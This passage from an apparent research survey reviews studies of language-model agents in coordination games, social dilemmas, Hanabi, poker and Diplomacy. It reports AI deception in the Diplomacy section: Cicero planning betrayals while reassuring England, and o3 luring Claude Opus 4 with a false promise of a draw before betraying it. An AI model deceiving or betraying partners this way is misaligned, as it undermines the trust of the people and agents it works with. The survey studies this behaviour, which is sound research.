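Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that every model they asked believed it faced a single partner. An agent acting on that belief would stick to its first successful letter, which would hinder wider agreement because different pairs start with different letters. Memorising the game's outcome would also not explain how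 a minority can overturn it. These are good arguments against the claim that the models reproduce a memorised result, but they don't rule out the weaker claim, which Flint Ashery and colleagues largely accept, that training taught the models to repeat what worked.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed on arbitrary choices only below a certain group size, and that size varied by model.

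### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, adds the problem of divided information, because each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

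On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. The player giving a hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card returns a token. If a player plays a card out of sequence, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

Suppose the red stack stands at 2, and A hints to B that B's fourth card is the only red one in B's hand. B can see the red 1 and 2 on the stack and no other red cards. Eight remain: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 3 is playable, so if B considers only what the hint literally says, there is a 25% chance that the card is playable.

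But A can see the card and chose to use a scarce token on it. Suppose A would give this hint 60% of the time if the card were a 3 and 10% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is a 3 rises from 25% to 0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 67%. If both players follow a convention that a hint about a single card means "play this", B can be almost certain. If B assumes this convention but A uses such hints to mean "never discard this", B may play the only red 5 too early. The team then loses a life and can no longer complete the red stack.

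Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models at Hanabi, with copies of the same model in every seat. Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five. The researchers used three scaffolds, which did different amounts of the bookkeeping:

- Watson gives the current state of the game and what hints have directly told each player.
- Sherlock adds a list, kept up to date by the game software, of every colour and number that each card could still be. It also gives strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities.
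- Mycroft removes these aids. The model writes down its own deductions each turn and gets them back on its next turn.

With Watson, reasoning models generally scored above 13 and the others below 10. Sherlock helped nearly all the reasoning models, the best of which averaged about 15 to 18, but it lowered the score of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3, apparently because its calculations confused them. Switching from Sherlock to Mycroft lowered scores by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3. Some apparent failures to understand a partner are therefore failures to remember what has happened. Other differences in set-up also affect scores, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in two-player games here but only 6 in an earlier benchmark.

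The best models scored roughly at the lower quartile of human scores from 80,699 games logged on the hobby site BoardGameGeek. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current frontier models play.

LLM-Coordination, a benchmark that Agashe, Fan and colleagues first released in 2023, also included Hanabi, along with two pursuit games. In Collab Capture, two agents corner an adversary, and in Collab Escape, they avoid an adversary while repairing generators to open an exit. To improve play in Hanabi, Agashe and colleagues had the model reason about its partner before answering, then check its answer for fatal mistakes.

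Sivakumaran and colleagues returned to these games with Qwen3-8B. The firmer evidence for their training method, ToM2Vec, comes from Hanabi, where it raised the model's score from 8.9 to 11.3 over 100 games. The model's success rate also rose from 67% to 100% in Capture and from 75% to 92% in Escape, but Capture had only six test games and Escape twelve, so each gain amounts to two extra wins. Prompting the untrained model to consider its partner also brought it to 100% in Capture.

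### What training on Hanabi changes

Ramesh and colleagues released two datasets from their games. HanabiLogs has records of 1,520 games, and HanabiRewards has ratings for each possible move in 560 games. Training the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded play of o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning on the move ratings helped much more, raising its score on new deals from about 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from about 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft.

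Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%. Instruction-following improved slightly, but the share of competition mathematics problems solved within ten tries stayed at 73.3%. In a group guessing game, teams of ten copies won 73% of 200 games, up from 61%, and a second run gave almost the same gain.

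The guessing game is the best evidence here that cooperative skill transferred. However, the team might win more often without coordinating any better, because each copy follows instructions and feedback more reliably.

### Testing whether a group is more than its members

In that game, each of the ten agents names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know one another's guesses or how many players there are. Suppose the target is 437 and all ten say 50. The total of 500 is too high, so all ten drop to 40, and the new total of 400 is too low. As long as the agents react identically, the total can only be a multiple of ten. To reach 437, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

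Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for this kind of complementary behaviour using mutual information. *I(X; Y)* measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. With *V* as the group's error and *Xₖ* as agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for the target, one of the tests calculates

*S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)*

A positive *S* means that the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the separate guesses do when their individual contributions are added up. For example, if an outcome depends only on whether two coins match, neither coin alone helps to predict it, but the two together determine it, so *S* is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

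Chance and shared trends can also make *S* positive, so Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which preserved each agent's habits but broke the links between agents.

The main experiment used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In a third of the groups, the agents had plain instructions. In another third, each agent also had a persona, and in the rest, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The test was positive in all three conditions when results were pooled over many groups, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. The test can therefore support a claim about many groups of one design, but not a claim that a particular group is coordinating.

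Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased this further. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction, and even then the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl didn't compare the groups with a single agent, so the experiment provides no evidence that ten agents do better than one.

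Advising agents to think about others can also backfire. In follow-up tests, some agents running the reasoning model Qwen3 got stuck in endless loops, partly because they were trying to model what the others were thinking. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's method as a way to check claims that a team is greater than the sum of its parts. The method is useful for that, but a developer still needs win rates to know whether the team performs well.

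### Unfamiliar partners

Most of these experiments use self-play, in which an agent's partners are copies of itself. Self-play overstates skill because copies already share conventions, and the score doesn't show whether an agent could adapt to a partner with different ones. For example, if one pair of delivery robots always passes on the left and another always passes on the right, each pair will have a perfect record, but robots from different pairs will block each other whenever they meet. Cross-play tests adaptation directly by pairing agents with partners they were not built or trained with. It is also closer to what happens when different firms' agents work on the same software.

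The card game Hanabi is the standard example of coordination that doesn't transfer well to new partners. Ramesh and colleagues report that earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning scored about 24 out of 25 in two-player self-play but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Self-play training rewards any convention that the two copies of a program share, however strange. For example, a hint of "red" could come to mean "discard your oldest card", which a new partner would not guess.

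Language models seem less prone to this. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams otherwise made up of o4-mini agents, using the Mycroft scaffold. In self-play, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. In the five-player game, the single Grok-3-mini agent added about 1.7 points. The two models can probably work together because they learned from similar human writing and so share many ordinary conventions. But the experiment covers one pair of models under one scaffold, and the focal-point results show that models' shared conventions have limits.

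Cross-play scores also depend heavily on the partner. In the kitchen game Overcooked, untrained Qwen3-8B averaged about 96 points over three layouts with a copy of itself, 81 with the small model Gemma-4-E4B and 167 with GPT-5.4. Qwen3-8B was equally skilled in all three cases, so measuring its own contribution requires keeping the partner fixed and changing only the agent. Sivakumaran and colleagues measured the 17-point gain this way, with GPT-5.4 as the partner. That gain is far smaller than the 71 points from replacing the Qwen partner with GPT-5.4.

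## Cooperating when selfish play pays more

In Hanabi, a player who hurts the team also lowers its own score, but in a social dilemma, a player who acts selfishly scores higher, at least for that round. An agent in a social dilemma can therefore understand its partner perfectly and still have a selfish reason not to cooperate, unless the rules of the game reward cooperation.

### What the early models did

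*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models in ten-round games against one another and against simple scripts. GPT-4 also played against people. All five models are long obsolete, but the findings help in interpreting later results.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and Akata and colleagues call the model unforgiving. But the script never retaliated, so each further defection earned GPT-4 10 points instead of 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the script would play, it defected in all ten rounds,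 which looks more like exploitation than a refusal to forgive. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

The models did worse in the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet at one player's favourite, that player gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Both get nothing if they don't meet. People often take turns, which gives each an average of 8.5 points a round. Against a script that took turns, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so they met in only half the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5. Yet when asked, it correctly predicted the script's next move from the fifth round on, an early case of the gap between belief and action that Sobotka and colleagues later measured. Asking GPT-4 for a prediction before each move improved its coordination, including with human partners.

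### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Later work suggested that better reasoning makes models cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a one-round public goods game with four players. Each player decides whether to contribute points to a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally, so a player gets back only half of each point they contribute. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in about a third when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first.

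Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. These are the numbers of trials, out of 100, in which each model cooperated:

| Without / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

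Cooperation is lower with reasoning in every pair. However, DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without reasoning and Claude mostly cooperated with it, so reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for selfish play. The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and its cooperation dropped only slightly. The larger drops for OpenAI and Google could partly come from other differences in training.

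Agents earned less when everyone in their group played selfishly. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, players in groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 in groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite a similar result from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games. Their own study is broader. It covers six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without it, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models met in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in all, under instructions to maximise their own points. They played four social dilemmas:

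- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs given earlier: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. Undercutting a rival at $5 by asking $4 brings in $6, and the same reasoning pushes the price down step by step to $2.
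- In the public goods game, three players share a pot that grows by half, so each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to the payer.
- In the trust game, an investor who has already put $1 into a partner's business decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money, and the partner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. Investing and sharing would give each player $10. But the partner always earns more by keeping everything, so an investor who foresees this holds on to the $4, and both end up with $4.

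When the models played each game only once, all the recent ones, with or without reasoning, defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed in only about 20% of public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that non-reasoning models now also fail to cooperate. The strongest evidence is from the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered directly, because Qwen3-30B, the other recent non-reasoning model, was prompted to think step by step.

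This result is weak evidence of how selfish the models are, because defecting is the best choice for an agent told to maximise its own points in a single round. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation was a mistake. In some transcripts, it identified one action as better in every case but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Instructions can greatly change how often a model cooperates. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models were asked to produce strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated with each other at a rate of 0.88 and its aggressive ones at 0.01. The rates for Claude 4.6 were 1 and 0. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other at a rate of 0.41.

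Newer models are not always less cooperative than older ones. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than any other factor. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. The OpenAI figures may overstate the decline because GPT-5 Nano is a very small model. Google's increase suggests that greater capability does not by itself make models selfish.

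A better explanation is that reasoning helps a model pursue a goal more consistently, and that models often assume the goal is to maximize their own score when a game is presented without context. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o planned its own five reasoning steps, and the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model trained toward a different default, as Claude seems to have been, can reason at length and still cooperate.

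### Repetition and reputation

Even a selfish agent can have good reason to cooperate if the rules change. Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of rule change, which they call cooperation mechanisms. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. With no mechanism, the six models scored only about 7%.

The most familiar mechanism is repetition. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the game continues with probability *d*. Both players follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after. Later rounds count for less because the game may end before they are played. If both players keep cooperating, each can expect

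*2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)*

A player who defects in the first round gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of *3 + d/(1 − d)*. Cooperation is therefore worth sustaining when

*2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d)*

Multiplying both sides by *1 − d* gives *2 ≥ 3 − 2d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. The study used *d* = 0.8, which makes cooperating worth 10 and defecting worth 7. Two rival shops can avoid undercutting each other for the same reason.

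The argument for cooperating works only if the players don't know which round is last. If both know, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Language models don't follow this reasoning consistently. Affonso found that Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round of such games, while Google's newest models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then always defected. Google's models therefore seem to cooperate for strategic reasons, whereas Anthropic's models must have some other reason as well.

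Repetition also leaves the bad outcome in place. If B defects in every round whatever A does, A loses 1 each time it cooperates and gains nothing later, so universal defection is still an equilibrium. With *d* at 0.8, these are the expected totals:

| | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **A always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. If A thinks that B uses grim trigger with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4 + 6*p* from grim trigger and 5 + 2*p* from always defecting, so A should cooperate when *p* is above 1/4. Repetition therefore makes A's best choice depend on its beliefs about B, which don't matter in the one-shot game.

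In the experiment, models saw the previous three rounds and recovered about 59% of the gain. Some of the loss came in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected before seeing any other player defect.

With the reputation mechanism, agents meet a new partner every round, so a victim cannot retaliate directly, but a cheat's next partner can see its record and refuse to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tried a simple record, which lists what happened in the partner's own recent rounds, and a fuller one, which also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved with others. In theory the extra detail helps because it shows whether an agent that defected was cheating a cooperator or punishing a known cheat.

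The models recovered 32% of the gain with the simple record and 23% with the fuller one. They were less willing to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, which removes much of the reward for a good reputation. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Difficulty using long histories might explain the lower recovery with the fuller record, but it wouldn't explain why the models cooperated more when they could expect fewer future rounds.

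### Mediators and contracts

The other two mechanisms let agents tie their actions to what others do. Each agent first proposes a set of terms. The agents then vote for as many proposals as they like and play under the one with the most votes.

A mediator is a third party that can act for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone has seen. Suppose the plan in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same payoff as if it had defected itself. Delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better, so A doesn't need to trust B.

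A contract moves payoffs between players according to what they do. Suppose a player who defects alone must transfer 2 to the other. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is now better for A in both cases, although the contract doesn't add to the total payoff.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller reputation record can do the same when the game is likely enough to continue. None of these four mechanisms removes the equilibrium in which everyone defects. For example, a player gains nothing by delegating to a mediator if the other player will defect without delegating, and a contract has no effect if the other player will reject it.

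The models recovered about 70% of the gain with mediators and 80% with contracts. Contracts probably worked better because they were easier for the weaker models, which usually accepted the winning contract and then easily found the right move. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have, and GPT-4o recovered only 24% of the gain in the games with mediators.

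Contracts also produced the most unequal results. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, which is possible only at someone else's expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, which agents working for strangers on the internet may not have.

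### When successful agents multiply

If users switch to whichever agents earn the most, the mix of agents will change over time. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this process, borrowed from evolutionary biology. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, the population starts with equal shares of all six models. At each step, every model's share changes by the rule

*new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff)*

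after which all the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

For example, in a population split equally between the grim trigger and always-defect strategies in the table above, grim trigger earns (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average and always defecting earns (7 + 5)/2 = 6, so one step raises grim trigger's share from 50% to about 52.5%. The larger its share, the more often it meets itself and the faster it grows, until the defectors are gone. If grim trigger started with less than a quarter of the population, it would die out instead. In the one-shot game, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so cooperation dies out from any mixed starting point.

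After 1,000 steps, the study's populations followed the same pattern. The share of the gain recovered rose from 59% to 99% with repetition and to almost exactly 100% with mediators and contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 7% to 2%. The process could not be run for reputation. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best earner in the original mix to second-worst by the end because the agents around it had changed.

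These figures are encouraging, but selection was limited to six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit the others. A developer who tuned an agent against this population might find a weakness that could not have appeared in the simulation.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Other recent studies report that LLM agents cooperate readily, and here too the instructions matter. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents set production levels in a market (a Cournot game) or bid for shares of a resource. When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit for the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. When the prompt covered many rounds, they changed their actions cautiously and slowly. They reached the best joint outcome in the resource game when the prompt explained why low bids would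 benefit everyone and advised them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones.

In that game, a player who bids *x₁* against *x₂* for a resource worth 2 earns *2x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁*. At the equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the resource each but earn 0.9. Either could then earn about 1.2 by raising its bid to about 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1, so keeping the bid low takes restraint. The agents did keep their bids low, but the prompt had supplied the strategy, so the result is evidence that they can carry out a cooperative plan, not that they would think of one.

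Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether agents that appear cooperative are responding to the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the final total is below the target of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining savings with probability *p*. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The group should therefore pay only when *p* is above 1/2.

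Four of the five models paid roughly their fair share at every level of risk above zero, including 10%. Human groups playing by the same rules in an earlier experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the models also paid when there was no risk, although this protected nobody. Rewording the prompt to remove moral language made little difference. A sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered made more, as these average contributions show:

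| Model | Neutral prompt, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the right pattern. A very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain paying when the risk is zero. Misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't fully explain the models' choices either. When the researchers asked in separate calls which plan had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions in the game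 barely changed.

Always paying a fair share works well in a group of copies of the same model, but the group misses the target if one agent pays less. All-Gemini groups never missed the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. Grok's groups could still reach the target with such a partner, but only because Grok paid more than its share. It often kept paying after the pool was full, perhaps because the prompt didn't show a running total.

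Selection gave a less hopeful result here than in the work by Tewolde and colleagues. Everyone in a group shares the same pool and faces the same catastrophe, so whoever pays less ends up with more than the others. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation of higher earners favoured Qwen, the model that paid least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that mixed across groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, partly because groups of fair sharers could now earn more than less successful groups. Replicator dynamics assumes a large, well-mixed population, so the near-perfect cooperation it predicts may not appear when a few agents compete mostly within their own group.

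### High-stakes dilemmas

GT-HarmBench, the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each with the structure of one of six standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from suitable entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. Two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases on average.

One of the games is Chicken, in which each side would like to stand firm while the other gives way, but disaster follows if both stand firm. These are the percentages of best outcomes for some of the 15 models:

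| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 92 | 70 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 26 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 | 35 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score but nearly opposite weaknesses. Gemini usually defects when that pays more, but it relies on its partner to cooperate when their interests align. GPT-5.2 gives up an advantage more often, but in Stag Hunt it often chooses hare, the safe option. It also regularly failed to choose stag in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues. Scores did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, and Llama 3.3, an older model, scored higher than most of the newer ones.

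Cobben and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of four models. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the result was poor, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when it was good. This doesn't show that the arguments caused the choices, because Claude may write more about welfare and cooperate more without one leading to the other.

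The researchers then added descriptions of five mechanisms to the scenarios for six of the models. A mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, while contracts raised it by only 3. Contracts succeeded in CoopEval, but there Tewolde and colleagues let agents design payments that made cooperation worthwhile, whereas the contracts here fixed one or more courses of action in advance. With these contracts in Chicken, models told that the other side would give way often stood firm, and the rate of mutual disaster rose from 6% to 38%. Non-binding messages between the players raised it to 26%.

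The mediators also differ. In GT-HarmBench, the mediator only recommends an action to each player. Recommendations can help players who need to match their choices, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that they cannot solve a social dilemma, because defecting still gives a player a higher payoff whatever the mediator recommends. Any improvement in the prisoner's dilemma must therefore come from the models' willingness to follow advice. A mediator that acts for the players doesn't depend on that willingness, so it should lose less of its effect as agents become more selfish or calculating.

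## Competing, bargaining and deceiving

Better rules can leave every player better off in a social dilemma, but not when one player's gain is another's loss. In that case, an agent has to expect its rivals to study its habits and mislead it. It therefore needs to act unpredictably, exploit its opponents' habits, bluff, and judge what the other side will accept.

### Why the best move can be random

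In matching pennies, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. If A shows heads with probability *p*, B earns 2*p* − 1 on average by showing tails and 1 − 2*p* by showing heads. B can choose whichever is better, so the most A can guarantee itself on average is −|2*p* − 1|, which reaches its maximum of zero when *p* is 1/2. If A shows heads 70% of the time, B can always show tails and win an average of 0.4 a round.

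Showing heads half the time protects a player only if the order is unpredictable. If a player strictly alternates, an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round. Playing at random protects A from exploitation but earns nothing extra from a weak opponent. If B shows heads 70% of the time, A does best by always showing heads, but this makes A predictable.

Language models have trouble choosing at random. Many favour a few numbers, such as 42, when asked for a random number between 1 and 100. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) found that models did much better at games whose equilibrium requires random play when they could run code and the prompt encouraged them to. They still struggled when the correct probabilities were less simple or when a familiar game was slightly changed. The models in that study are old, but the open-weight models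 that Sobotka and colleagues tested in 2026 still favoured the letter A, which an opponent could exploit.

A random-number generator can supply an agent with randomness, but the agent still needs to know which probabilities to use and when randomness helps, which GPT-4o sometimes misjudged in tests by Tewolde and colleagues.

In poker, the right probabilities of bluffing and calling depend on the stakes. Suppose the pot holds $100, and A, whose hand is either unbeatable or worthless, bets another $100. B can fold or pay $100 to call. Calling wins B $200 if A is bluffing and loses $100 if A isn't, so B is indifferent between calling and folding when one third of A's bets are bluffs. A should therefore bluff once for every two bets with an unbeatable hand. B should call half the time, because a bluff then gains $100 as often as it loses $100. If B folds 70% of the time instead, each bluff earns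 A $40 on average, and A should bluff with every worthless hand until B notices.

### Contests between models

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 to let general-purpose models play one another in public. In its first event, eight models played chess from written descriptions of the board, without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Some matches were lopsided because a model kept proposing illegal moves. Both players see the whole board in chess, so it tests calculation more than bluffing or reading an opponent.

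Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out before the werewolves eliminate everyone else. Google reported at the time that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these results are from an earlier generation of models.

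The poker event used two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em, in which luck can hide a difference in skill for a long time. Suppose a player's result over 100 hands typically varies by about 100 minimum bets, and a better player gains an average of five minimum bets over those hands. Distinguishing that advantage from luck with the usual 95% confidence would take about 150,000 hands. A win in a short match is therefore weak evidence that the winning model is the better poker player.

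### Diplomacy with and without a planner

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete as European powers. They negotiate in private and then write orders that take effect at the same time. They need one another's help to advance, but nothing makes them keep their promises.

In November 2022, Meta's researchers presented Cicero, a Diplomacy program, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters handled the conversation, and a separate planning algorithm chose the moves. On each turn, Cicero predicted what every player would do from the board and the conversation so far. The planner then improved those predictions by working out which moves would serve each player best, while keeping them close to what people usually do. In simplified form, it gave move *a* a probability proportional to

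*h(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)*

where *h(a)* is how often people would choose the move, *u(a)* is its expected payoff, and λ sets how strongly the plan sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, but the second is worth 1 more. With λ at 0.5, the planner raises the second move's probability to about 65%. With a very large λ, it leaves the probability near 20%.

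The language model then wrote to each player based on the moves Cicero had planned for itself and that player, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position. Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game.

Meta's researchers meant Cicero to be largely honest, with messages that matched its plans when it sent them. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) pointed to games in which Cicero nevertheless planned betrayals. Playing France, for example, it agreed with Germany to move against England and then assured England of its support.

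General-purpose models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without a planner or special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy and colleagues built a scaffold that describes the board clearly enough for a 24-billion-parameter model to finish games reliably. Larger models performed best, though smaller ones played adequately. In exhibition games Duffy described in June 2025, o3 often won by deceiving its allies. In one, it drew Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed Opus. The models played each other in these games, so the results don't show whether any could match Cicero's record against people.

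### Who gets the better deal

A seller's reservation price is the lowest price it will accept, and a buyer's is the highest it will pay. Both sides can gain from a deal only if the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, and the difference is the bargaining surplus. If a seller will accept $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $100, the surplus is $40. At a price of $75, the seller gets $15 of it and the buyer gets $25.

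Each side usually knows only its own reservation price, so bargaining consists largely of influencing what the other side believes. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay at most $100. If they split the surplus equally, the bicycle sells for $80. If the buyer finds the same bicycle elsewhere for $80, it will pay this seller no more than that, and an equal split gives a price of $70. A buyer that only pretends to have the other offer also pays $70 if the seller believes it. But a buyer that insists on paying no more than $55 loses a deal that would have benefited both sides.

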